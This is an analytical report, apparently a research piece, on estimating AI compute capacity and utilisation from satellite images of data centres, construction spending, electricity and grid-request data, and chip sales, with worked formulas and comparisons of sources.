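Misidentifying equipment caused a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW). They realised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later identified the equipment correctly. They might not have noticed the mistake if the estimate had been plausible. The method also fails at Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of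 the company's Trainium chips.

Estimates are more reliable when they combine several kinds of evidence. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle operates for OpenAI, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. The range can be much wider. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, put Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 at roughly 200–500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so this was not an independent test.

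Power capacity at Colossus could be estimated more closely from its substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW substation, which suggested another 150 MW. This matched the extra supply the utility had said xAI would receive.

Permits understated the number of generators at xAI's site. FAS reported that the company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Permits can also overstate what a company will build, because plans change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

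### How much of the world's capacity the database covers

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated coverage at about 15% when the database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites. By September 2026, the database had 86 sites and covered an estimated 44%.

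If the sites in the database hold 46% of all capacity, the world total is 2.2 times theirs. Across the interval, the multiple ranges from 1.3 (at 79% coverage) to 3.3 (at 30%). Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing the database with its own estimate of chip sales, so scaling up the database this way reproduces that estimate and can't serve as a separate check on it.

The database is more likely to miss sites of less than 100 MW, because they attract less news coverage, and sites in the many places where governments do not publish permits online. It also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. It is therefore a better guide to when the largest sites will open than to how much compute exists in total.

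### The Census Bureau's construction series

Spending on data-centre construction in the United States reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, 8% higher than in September and 93.9% higher than a year earlier, according to Peck's *Data center boom stays red-hot* (2026). An annual rate is the month's spending, adjusted for the season and multiplied by 12, so builders did about $8.8 billion of work that month. The Census Bureau used to include data centres only in its figures for private offices. It began listing them separately in July 2024, after years of requests from contractors, according to NAIOP's *Diving deeper into construction spending*.

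The Census Bureau's monthly figure for data centre construction spending measures work done during the month, regardless of when the project began or when the owner pays. According to the bureau's *Definitions of Construction*, it includes the building, electrical work, central air conditioning, backup power, site preparation and utility connections, along with architects' fees and the contractor's profit. It excludes land and "racks or servers in data centers", so a company that replaces every chip in an existing hall with a faster one may add nothing to the figure. The figure also includes data centres that do no AI work.

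Construction makes up roughly 20% of a data centre's full cost, according to estimates cited by Axios (2026). At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion of construction per gigawatt of IT power, October's rate of spending would pay for about 9 GW a year. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's figure includes land, which the Census Bureau's figure excludes. Much of that capacity will also open later. The sites that Epoch AI tracked at its database's launch took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power, though some of these dates are projections.

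The survey behind the series has serious weaknesses. The Census Bureau's methodology document, *Construction Spending*, explains that the bureau takes projects from a commercial list, includes virtually every one worth at least $100 million, and asks the owners each month how much work they have done. Answering is voluntary, and in 2025 owners responded for only 17.9% of private nonresidential projects. The bureau had to fill in 77.8% of the value itself. It does not give separate rates for data centres.

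When an owner does not answer the survey, the bureau assumes that the project has advanced at the average pace of similar projects that did report. If those projects completed work worth 5% of their total cost in a given month after starting, the bureau adds $50 million for a $1 billion project that did not report. It adds at least 1% of the project's cost each month. A stalled data centre whose owner ignores the survey can therefore keep adding to measured spending, so the series could be slow to show widespread delays.

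The bureau also adds 25% to private nonresidential construction to allow for projects missing from the list. Large data centres are probably harder to miss than small building jobs, so this may overstate the level of data centre spending. As in Foss's work on factory motors, a constant percentage error does not affect the growth rate. Rising prices raise measured growth, because the bureau does not adjust for them.

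Each monthly release of construction spending data revises the previous two months, and the release of May data revises figures further back, as the Census Bureau's *About the Survey* explains. In 2026, that release revised the seasonally adjusted figures back to January 2019, according to Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure*.

Revisions to the data-centre figures appear to have been large. Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (March 2026) reported that spending on data centres overtook spending on offices in December 2025, at about $3.5 billion that month, or $42 billion a year. In the figures Peck charted nine months later, data centres overtook offices in April 2025, and data-centre spending was already at an annual rate of about $54 billion in October 2025. Seasonal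 adjustment may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

According to the Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026), a trend in a single category can take as long as eight months to establish. Data-centre spending had risen for 11 months in a row by October, so the upward trend is clear, although the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

### Announced projects and finished ones

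Announcements are the least reliable evidence of capacity, because they are easy to make and often come before a developer has secured power or permits. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, to be operational by the third quarter of 2025. A satellite image taken the day before showed that work had begun. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But FAS found that 18 days earlier workers had not finished laying the foundations, and that the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". In the April announcement it also postponed completion of the initial phase to December 2026, more than a year after the original opening date.

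Many projects never get that far. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) followed more than 350 projects of over 100 MW that developers had announced since early 2021. The institute, which certifies data centres, concluded that 51% of the projects proposed between 2021 and 2024 would be scaled back or not built. This is a forecast based on their current state:

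| State of projects proposed in 2021–2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Early phases in operation | 12% |
| In planning or development, nothing yet in operation | 37% |
| Uncertain, delayed or stalled | 48% |
| Cancelled | 3% |

Developers had cancelled very few projects, and some of the 48% may recover. But only about one project in eight had opened even its first phase.

Uptime Institute expects half of all such proposals to be built and half of those to reach their planned power. It concludes that only 25% of the planned power will ever be used, but this counts data centres that fall short of their plans as contributing nothing. If those data centres reached half their planned power on average, the share would be 37.5%. Developers proposed 181 GW in 2025, twice as much as in 2024, so a 25% share would be 45 GW and a 37.5% share would be 68 GW.

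A project's stage is a better guide to future capacity than its announced size. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) used an industry model from the research firm SemiAnalysis. About three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due to open in 2027 in the model's top 20 states was already under construction. The model also included 62.2 GW of additions nationwide for 2028, but builders had not started on most of it.

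### Delays and local opposition in late 2026

Data center projects were already running late before political obstacles arose. In July, Patrizio reported that up to half of the capacity planned for 2026 could face delays (*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, 2026). In September, Martucci reported that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, threatened even projects backed by large technology companies (*The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, 2026).

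Opposition then led several states to change their rules. In August Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had once courted the industry, issued an order that would temporarily halt about 1,800 projects, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed new restrictions the same month, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Barkin and colleagues called a prolonged freeze on Texas permits the biggest risk to American construction. In the November elections Democrats gained governorships in states with 37% of the country's planned capacity, according to Jassem's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

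Two estimates of the effect appear to differ widely. The energy analytics firm Orennia found that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk after the elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, as Wilden reported in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (2026). The investment bank Morgan Stanley expected only about 5 GW to be delayed from 2028 to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

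The estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Orennia's figure covers all the plans exposed to new rules, including many that developers would probably have abandoned anyway. Morgan Stanley's 5 GW is the capacity that the bank expects to open a year late, about 8% of what SemiAnalysis expected for 2028. It may be too low, since the bank was arguing at the time that AI shares had fallen too far.

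These delays are not evidence that customers want less compute. A permit freeze reduces future supply without reducing demand, so an analyst who used construction to measure demand would wrongly conclude that demand had fallen. Opposition can also raise spending temporarily if developers hurry to build before new limits take effect, a possibility Axios raised when spending jumped in July.

### Capacity and timing, but not use

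Physical evidence is most useful for setting upper limits. The equipment in the Omaha building would overheat if it gave off more than about 210 MW of heat for long, so its IT power cannot stay above that level. But the cooling towers would look the same from above if half the racks were empty. Companies choose cooling equipment to handle peak load and can install it before the chips arrive, so Epoch AI goes too far when it writes that newly installed cooling indicates how much IT power is "really being used today".

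Satellite images show little change once a site is open. FAS concluded that they are better for tracking construction than operations, because the main sign of activity at a finished data centre is parked vehicles, which suggest only that staff are there. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a building is in operation. Neither method reveals which company is renting the chips, or how many more it would rent if it could.

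Images give firmer evidence about timing. A hall without a roof, a power supply or cooling has no capacity in service, whatever its owner has announced. In April 2025, the foundations of the data centre at Ajman were still unfinished, so an analyst could tell that it was unlikely to open by September.

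## What do electricity data show about how hard data centres are working?

A data centre's electricity use changes as soon as its chips start or stop working, while the finished building looks much the same whether they are busy or idle. Metered power is therefore more closely linked to computation than anything else an outsider might observe. But utilities rarely publish individual customers' meter readings. Most public megawatt figures describe the power that developers have contracted or applied for, and most national totals come from models.

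### Consumption, contracts and requests

| Figure | What it measures | Who publishes it | Usual level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered consumption | Electricity delivered over a period | Government agencies, from utilities' reports; some large companies | A state's commercial customers by month; a company's whole fleet by year |
| Contracted capacity | The most power a utility has agreed to supply | Utilities, in filings with regulators | A utility's total |
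| Connection requests | Power that developers have applied for | Utilities and grid operators, in planning forecasts | A utility's or region's total |

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects electricity sales data from utilities but counts data centres as commercial customers, along with shops and offices. In Virginia, commercial sales rose by nearly 30 million megawatt-hours between 2019 and 2025, according to *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers* (2026), an EIA article reprinted by CleanTechnica. That is an extra 3.4 gigawatts (GW) of demand on average. The EIA attributed most of the growth to data centres, but electric vehicles and building electrification also contributed, and the sales figures do not separate the three.

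Company totals have a similar problem. Using company disclosures and utility data, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple together used about 118 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. That total includes email, shopping and video as well as AI.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission recently approved a rule requiring utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts (MW) or more to a register of large loads, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The rule covers PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC.

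Analysts relate electricity consumption to capacity using the load factor, which is the average power drawn over a period divided by a stated maximum. For example, a data centre with 100 MW of IT capacity and a PUE of 1.2 would draw 120 MW at full load, and its owner might contract for 150 MW to leave a margin. If the site draws 84 MW on average over a month and 105 MW at its peak, its load factor is 80% when measured against the metered peak but 56% when measured against the contracted capacity.

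Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that data centres use around 50% of their connection capacity on average, because they need spare equipment and time for maintenance. It adds that this ratio is poorly documented.

Confusing capacity with consumption causes large errors. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reported that the grid supplied about 64.4 GW to American data centres in 2025. At that rate all year, they would have consumed 564 TWh, whereas Berkeley Lab's figures imply about 234 TWh. S&P Global includes cryptocurrency mining and Berkeley Lab does not, but mining is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The 64.4 GW is probably closer to capacity than to average use. Downing (2026), *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*, has the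 wrong unit in its headline. The Harvard-led estimate it reports is 82 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 9.4 GW.

### From measured power to utilisation

Dividing a site's measured power by its PUE gives its IT power. Dividing that by the site's IT capacity gives the share of full IT power in use, here called m. For the example site, m is 84 ÷ (1.2 × 100), or 0.70.

This is higher than utilisation, because idle equipment also draws power. Suppose that each machine draws a share i of its full power when idle and all of it when working. If a share u of the machines is working, then

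m = i + (1 − i) × u

Solving for u gives

u = (measured power ÷ (PUE × IT capacity) − i) ÷ (1 − i)

If i is 20%, the example site's utilisation is (0.70 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 62.5%. Foss's calculation for factory motors did not include i because a motor that is switched off draws no power.

The best public evidence on i, the share of its rated power that an idle AI server draws, is thin. Berkeley Lab assumes 20%, which it takes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Industry experts told the researchers that the share could reach 50% in commercial data centres, especially those answering users' requests, because operators turn off power-saving settings so that servers respond faster. That explanation is plausible, but nobody offered measurements to support the 50% figure, so it remains a hypothesis. A hardware architect at a large chip maker supported the 20% figure but could not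 confirm that it holds once customers manage the machines themselves. Berkeley Lab used 30% as its high case.

For a whole site, i is probably somewhat higher than for a server alone, because storage and network equipment tends to draw power steadily.

Working servers also draw less than their rated power. Latif and colleagues, whose 2024 measurements Berkeley Lab cites, trained models on a server with eight Nvidia H100s and recorded a maximum draw of about 8.4 kilowatts, which is about 82% of the manufacturer's 10.2-kilowatt rating. If w is the share of rated power that working equipment draws (about 82% for this server), the denominator in the formula becomes w − i.

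| Idle draw, as a share of rated power | Utilisation if working draw is 100% | Utilisation if working draw is 82% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62.5% | 81% |
| 30% | 57% | 77% |
| 50% | 40% | 62.5% |

One exact meter reading is therefore compatible with anything from 40% to 81%, even for an analyst who knows the site's IT capacity and PUE.

Outsiders usually have to estimate those as well. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power from satellite images are mostly within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With that margin of error, the example site's IT capacity could be anywhere from 71 to 140 MW and its utilisation anywhere from 37.5% to 97.5%, assuming that idle draw is 20% of capacity and working draw is 100%. The PUE matters less if it comes from the right kind of building. Berkeley Lab puts the 2024 average at 1.145 for American facilities with AI equipment and 1.45 for all data centres. The example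 site's utilisation would be 67% with the first figure and 47% with the second.

The formula is more dependable for changes at one site. If the example site's average draw rises from 84 to 96 MW and nobody has added equipment, more of the machines are working or they are working harder. An analyst has to rule out new equipment because filling empty racks raises power use without raising utilisation. The size of the increase in utilisation still depends on idle draw. It is 12.5 percentage points if i is 20%, and 20 points if i is 50%.

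### Why a busy chip may do little useful calculation

The u in the formula is closest to the share of chips that are busy. It is a poor guide to MFU, the share of their peak calculation speed that chips achieve, because a chip can draw a lot of power while its arithmetic units wait for data.

During inference, a chip can appear busy while doing little arithmetic. To produce one token, it has to read all the model's parameters from memory and perform about two operations with each. A single H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it takes 21 milliseconds to read a model of 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each. The 140 billion operations take only 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's rated 8-bit speed. When the chip serves one user, it spends about 0.3% of its time on arithmetic, but a monitoring tool would register it as busy throughout.

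Serving many users together is far more efficient, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. With 128 users, the arithmetic takes 9 milliseconds and the chip reaches up to 43% of its peak speed. In practice it reaches less, since it must also read what each user has written so far. So at night, when there are fewer requests to combine, a data centre's token output can fall much further than its power use. Enskat and Wiesner's tests showed the same effect in training.

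Training jobs also lose time while still using electricity. Thousands of chips have to exchange results after each step, and the faster chips wait for the slowest. When a chip fails, the job restarts from its last saved state and repeats the work done since then. Some operators run dummy calculations during pauses to stop the site's power draw from swinging too fast for the grid.

Better software can raise output with little or no extra power. If xAI had met its target of raising MFU from 11% to 50%, the same chips would have done about 4.5 times as much calculation. Their power use could not have risen nearly as much, because busy chips draw a large part of their full power even at low MFU. Flat electricity use is therefore weak evidence that AI use has stopped growing.

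### Why developers request more power than they need

A connection request is a developer's application to a utility or grid operator for a stated amount of power. These requests are much easier to find than meter readings, but they far exceed the capacity that developers will build. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) explains why.

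A developer can often build a data centre in two to three years, but a utility may need longer to supply it with power. Large transformers take about three years to arrive, and sometimes five. The developer does not know which utility will be ready first, so it applies to several. If it wants one 200 MW site and applies to five utilities, their connection queues grow by a total of 1,000 MW.

Applying for a grid connection costs developers little, and they usually sign a binding contract only after the utility has told them what the connection will cost and when it is likely to be ready. Suppose an application costs $100,000 and a site with timely power is worth an extra $50 million. A 1% chance of using the place in the queue is then worth $500,000, five times the cost of applying. A former Texas utility commissioner said that developers will keep buying queue positions under such conditions.

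Speculators add to the duplication. Some developers apply before they have a customer, and several may compete for the same one. Meta's former energy strategy director said technology companies receive bids for the same project several times. A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centres under construction, although some of that gap reflects projects at an early stage.

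Utilities have few ways to remove the duplicates. PJM had no way to check whether a project in one utility's territory also appeared in another's, according to public-interest groups in a federal case that London Economics International cites. Utilities also have little reason to be sceptical. Many American utilities earn a regulated return on what they invest, so a forecast of high demand can justify new power plants and lines that increase their profits. If the data centres never arrive, other customers may have to pay much of the cost.

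London Economics tried to measure how much forecasts overstate data-centre growth by comparing them with the supply of chips. It added up forecasts from grid operators and utilities covering about 77% of US generating capacity, using the lower figure wherever there was a range, and got 57 GW of growth over 2025–2030. It estimated that all the chips the world could make in those years would draw 63 GW, including cooling and other equipment. For the forecasts to be right, American data centres would need more than 90% of the world's new chips, although the United States accounted for slightly less than half of demand.

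This calculation is less convincing than the evidence on duplicate applications. It assumes that production of AI chips grows by 10.7% a year and that power per chip rises by about 3% a year. Nvidia's B200 is rated at about 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100 one generation earlier, so the same number of chips can use far more power than London Economics allowed for. Berkeley Lab uses analysts' shipment data to forecast that the average consumption of American data centres will rise by 52 GW between 2024 and 2030. Equipment that draws 52 GW on average would draw considerably more at full load. The 52 GW includes ordinary servers, but it still suggests that a worldwide limit of 63 GW is too low. London Economics did the work for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group concerned about who would pay for new power plants and gas pipelines.

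### How grid operators discount requests

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, publishes both the large-load forecast that transmission companies submit and its own adjusted version. In its 2025 forecast, ERCOT assumed that new data centres would open about six months late. It also counted them at about half the power they had requested, because data centres already connected were drawing about half of what they had asked for.

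*AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026), a study of electricity prices and data-centre growth, reports that ERCOT forecast 33 GW of new demand from AI data centres and cryptocurrency mining by 2031. Its simulations of Texas assume growth of 6 GW a year, a compromise between the two versions of the forecast. Developers had plans for roughly 100 GW of data centres in the state.

ERCOT's ratio corrects for connected sites that draw less than they requested, but not for projects that are never built, because those never appear among the connected sites. It may also underestimate the eventual demand of projects that do get built, since a new data centre can take years to fill and uses less electricity until then.

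Data centres' requests for capacity to AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, fell from about 30 GW to about 13 GW after new terms made requests expensive. The state's regulator approved the terms in July 2025. They require large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. Under such terms, the example site with a contract for 150 MW would pay for at least 127.5 MW, although its peak is only 105 MW.

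Some of the missing 17 GW probably represents real projects that developers moved to states with easier terms, and some may represent reduced safety margins. London Economics International found that minimum payments elsewhere ranged from 50% to 85% of contracted capacity, and that commitments could be as short as one year. A gigawatt of requests is therefore stronger evidence of developers' intentions where the terms are stricter. Even a signed contract shows only the peak power a developer expects to need years later.

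### National totals come from assumed utilisation

Published totals for a country or the world look like measurements of consumption, but most of them are calculations. Berkeley Lab starts with market researchers' data on shipments of servers and chips. It assumes that AI servers last five years, which gives the number installed, and then estimates the average power of each type:

Average power = working power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

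It multiplies average power by the number of servers, adds storage and networking, and multiplies the total by the PUE. For 2024, this gave 192 TWh, or 4.7% of American electricity.

The utilisation in this equation is an assumption. Berkeley Lab sets it at 80% for AI training and, by 2030, at 20% for inference. It lowered the inference figure from the previous edition's 40% after industry experts explained that operators buy enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many of them underused the rest of the time. The experts agreed with one another, but the researchers found no measurements to confirm the new figure.

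In the forecast for 2030, training accounts for about 20% of AI servers' power and inference for 80%. With utilisation of 80% for training and 20% for inference, the average is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. An analyst who takes the forecast of 649 TWh, subtracts the electricity used by cooling and other equipment, divides by the number of AI servers and solves for utilisation will get the same 32%. Berkeley Lab used that utilisation to produce the forecast, so the result is not independent evidence of how hard the servers will work.

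The choice greatly affects the total. When Berkeley Lab also ran the model with inference utilisation and idle power both at 30%, consumption in 2030 rose from 649 to 782 TWh with the same equipment. Combining all its high and low assumptions gave a range of 521–843 TWh.

Errors in the number of chips can also hide errors in utilisation. The market researchers' later forecasts of chip shipments for 2030 were as much as 50% lower than earlier ones, partly because they expected fewer but more powerful chips. They also had no breakdown by country for custom chips such as Google's TPUs, so Berkeley Lab assumed all of them went to the United States. If Berkeley Lab counted too many chips and assumed too little work for each, the errors could offset each other and leave its estimate of total electricity use correct.

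Agreement between forecasters is weak support for the same reason. Berkeley Lab describes the International Energy Agency's (IEA) method as broadly consistent with its own, yet their projections of American consumption in 2030 differed widely. The IEA's 2025 projection was about 430 TWh. Berkeley Lab attributes the gap to different assumptions about shipments.

Chen and colleagues report an IEA estimate that data centres worldwide used about 415 TWh in 2024. Storrow (2026), in *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*, reported a rise that would bring the 2025 total to about 485 TWh. The IEA now expects 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

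Even the current total for US data centre electricity use is uncertain. Crosier and colleagues give more than 200 TWh for 2025, or 4.8% of national demand. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* attributes a share of roughly 7% to the IEA, which would be about 285 TWh. These estimates for the same year differ by around 40%, which is more than the annual growth that either the IEA or Berkeley Lab reports. Comparing one source's figure for one year with another source's figure for the next could therefore show a large rise or fall that did not happen.

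### A government count of data-centre power

The EIA has started to replace these models with reports from operators. In March 2026 it launched three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies in those places and asked each to report on at least one data centre (EIA, 2026). The questions covered electricity consumption, energy sources, cooling and "server metrics". The agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Congress in a letter that a second round would cover at least three more states. In the same letter, the EIA called the pilots a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey.

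On November 27, 2026, the EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News reported that it would cover every data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, with about 1,400 respondents a year. 商傳媒 reported that it would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. The EIA plans to run the survey in 2027, and the first national figures would cover 2026. 商傳媒 also reported that Congress passed a bill on December 1 to bring computing sites into the EIA's regular reports on electricity sales.

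A metered national total would show whether the models are roughly right, but it would not be enough to work out utilisation, because high idle power and heavy use can produce the same total. To calculate utilisation, the EIA would also need to ask how much IT capacity each site has in service and how much power it draws when idle. The notice did not list the questions. The EIA plans to publish only combined statistics, so nobody outside the agency could apply the formula to a single site. An annual total also cannot separate busy hours from quiet ones.

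The notice also did not say whether companies would have to answer. In April, however, the administrator had told senators that the agency planned a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Making answers mandatory could decide whether the survey succeeds, since the Federal Reserve's voluntary survey of factory power ended after too many companies stopped responding.

### Power that the utility's meter misses

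A growing number of data centres generate some of their own electricity, and power that never crosses the utility's meter does not appear in its sales. The correct input for the utilisation formula is

Total power = grid supply + on-site generation − exports to the grid

If gas turbines supplied 30 of the example site's 84 MW, the utility would record only 54 MW. An analyst who used that figure, with idle draw at 20% of full-load power, would estimate utilisation at 31% instead of 62.5%. Batteries can also make the utility's readings differ from the site's power use over a few hours, but over a month their charging and discharging nearly cancel out.

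Backup generators cause a much smaller error, because environmental rules often limit diesel engines to a few hundred hours a year or less. They can still make data from a single hot afternoon misleading. London Economics International notes that data centres can respond to high prices by switching to their own generators or by moving work to another region. Either way, the site draws less power from the grid, although the company may be doing as much computing as before. Turbines that run all year are a larger problem, and some data centres may have no grid connection. The EIA asks about on-site generation in its pilot surveys for this reason, but until it publishes results, outsiders have to rely on air permits, gas supplies and photographs.

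Thermal cameras can show which generators are running. After local officials said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis were in use, the Southern Environmental Law Center released thermal images in which 33 were giving off heat. The images were good evidence that those turbines were on, but did not show how much power each produced or how much of it went to the chips.

Heat from the data centre itself is harder to interpret. The example site's IT equipment would give off 20–50 MW of heat even if every server were idle, so a warm building may be doing very little computing. A cold building is almost certainly not running. Cooling towers also carry away much of the heat in water vapour, so their surface temperature does not rise in proportion to the power used inside. A series of images taken in similar weather can show when a new hall has started up, which helps in estimating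 the deployment lag of its chips.

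## What do chip sales, trade and freight figures show?

Chip makers report their revenue every quarter, regardless of what their customers disclose. Their sales figures therefore cover most of the world's AI compute, including sites that nobody has spotted on satellite images. But few chip makers publish how many chips they sell, so analysts estimate the number from revenue. These estimates count chips delivered, some of which may still be in storage.

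### From revenue to a chip count

Nvidia reports its revenue from "compute" products separately from its networking revenue. Epoch AI converts the compute figure into chips one type at a time:

Chips of one type = compute revenue × hardware share × that type's share of hardware sales ÷ average price

The hardware share, 95–99%, removes software and cloud services. Nvidia does not regularly break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI infers the split from remarks on earnings calls. It takes prices from news reports and analysts, and gives each one a range:

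| Chip | Period | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 ("Hopper") | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20, a slower chip for China | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| GB200 ("Blackwell", the next generation) | 2025 | $33,000–42,000 |

In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. If 97% of that was hardware, and Hopper chips made up 80% of the hardware, they brought in $79.4 billion. At $28,200 each, that is 2.8 million chips. The highest and lowest prices in the 2024 range give 2.5 million and 3.2 million.

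Prices are uncertain partly because Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs 38% more than the chips alone. Nvidia receives only a small part of that premium overall, because firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provided a rare check on Epoch AI's chip estimates when he said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's total was 2% lower in chips but 7% lower in compute, because it undercounted Blackwells and each GB200 Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents. The check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI adjusted its model with Nvidia's figure in view. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that fixing a coding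 error pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back to almost what it had been.

Google's TPUs need a longer chain of assumptions. Broadcom, which helps design them and manages their production, earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Roughly 65% of this came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for 90% of those, or about $12 billion. Epoch AI then estimates what Google pays for each chip:

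Price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

If a TPUv7 costs $5,000 to make, a 60% margin gives a price of $12,500. Margins of 50% and 65% give $10,000 and $14,300. The mix of TPU versions matters even more. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions, mainly to have newer versions replace older ones sooner. The revision raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%.

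Epoch AI's largest known error was in an estimate it made without sales revenue data. It scaled up from two large sites to estimate that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon then disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that span a factor of about two for most chips and quarters. The totals also include chips that owners have since retired, but these make little difference while sales are growing so fast.

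### Assigning chips to owners

Nvidia says what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, but does not name them individually. Epoch AI divides that share among the customers using Nvidia's statements, analysts' estimates and the customers' own capital spending.

Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that revenue, so Meta's share of data-centre revenue was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%. Keeping the share at 11% in 2025 would imply that Meta spent a smaller part of its capital budget on Nvidia chips than in 2024, during an AI expansion. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%.

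For most of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud providers, which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, made up about half of its data-centre revenue. The analysts' figures added up to less than this, so Epoch AI increased the shares of Amazon and Google and estimated a larger one for Oracle. Because the shares have to add up to Nvidia's total, an error in one company's share tends to cause an opposite error in another's.

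Large buyers also get discounts. If hyperscalers account for a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each dollar buys them more chips than the market average by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is 50% and d is 5–10%, the factor is 1.03–1.06, so Meta's 13% share of revenue would correspond to 13.4–13.8% of the chips.

Epoch AI used power capacity to estimate how many chips CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, had in service. CoreWeave disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 MW in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. A separate calculation from server specifications gave 1,454 watts. CoreWeave later disclosed only its power capacity, which reached 850 MW at the end of 2025. Allowing for newer chips that draw more power, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave had 497,000 chips in service, equivalent to 781,000 H100s.

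Epoch AI checked this fleet against CoreWeave's revenue. Assuming market rental prices and that customers rented 80% of the chips' hours, the fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion. At 90%, it would have earned about $5.5 billion, so the match supports the combination of fleet size, price and utilisation but doesn't confirm each one separately.

By the end of 2025, the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the compute in Epoch AI's data, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent much of it to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes separate estimates of how much compute each leading developer uses. These estimates count all the capacity available to the developer, including any that is idle.

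### How much of what was sold is in service?

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that builds servers. The server maker still has to assemble and ship the machine, and the data centre has to install it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows how much this deployment lag matters. Companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025:

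| Deployment lag | In service at the end of 2025 | Share of all compute sold | OpenAI's share of compute in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million H100e | 100% | 9% |
| One quarter | 16 million H100e | 80% | 11% |
| Two quarters | 12 million H100e | 60% | 14–15% |

The last column assumes that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, Epoch AI's central estimate. Nobody counted the chips in service, so the 16 million is the total sold by the end of September, and the 12 million is the total sold by the end of June.

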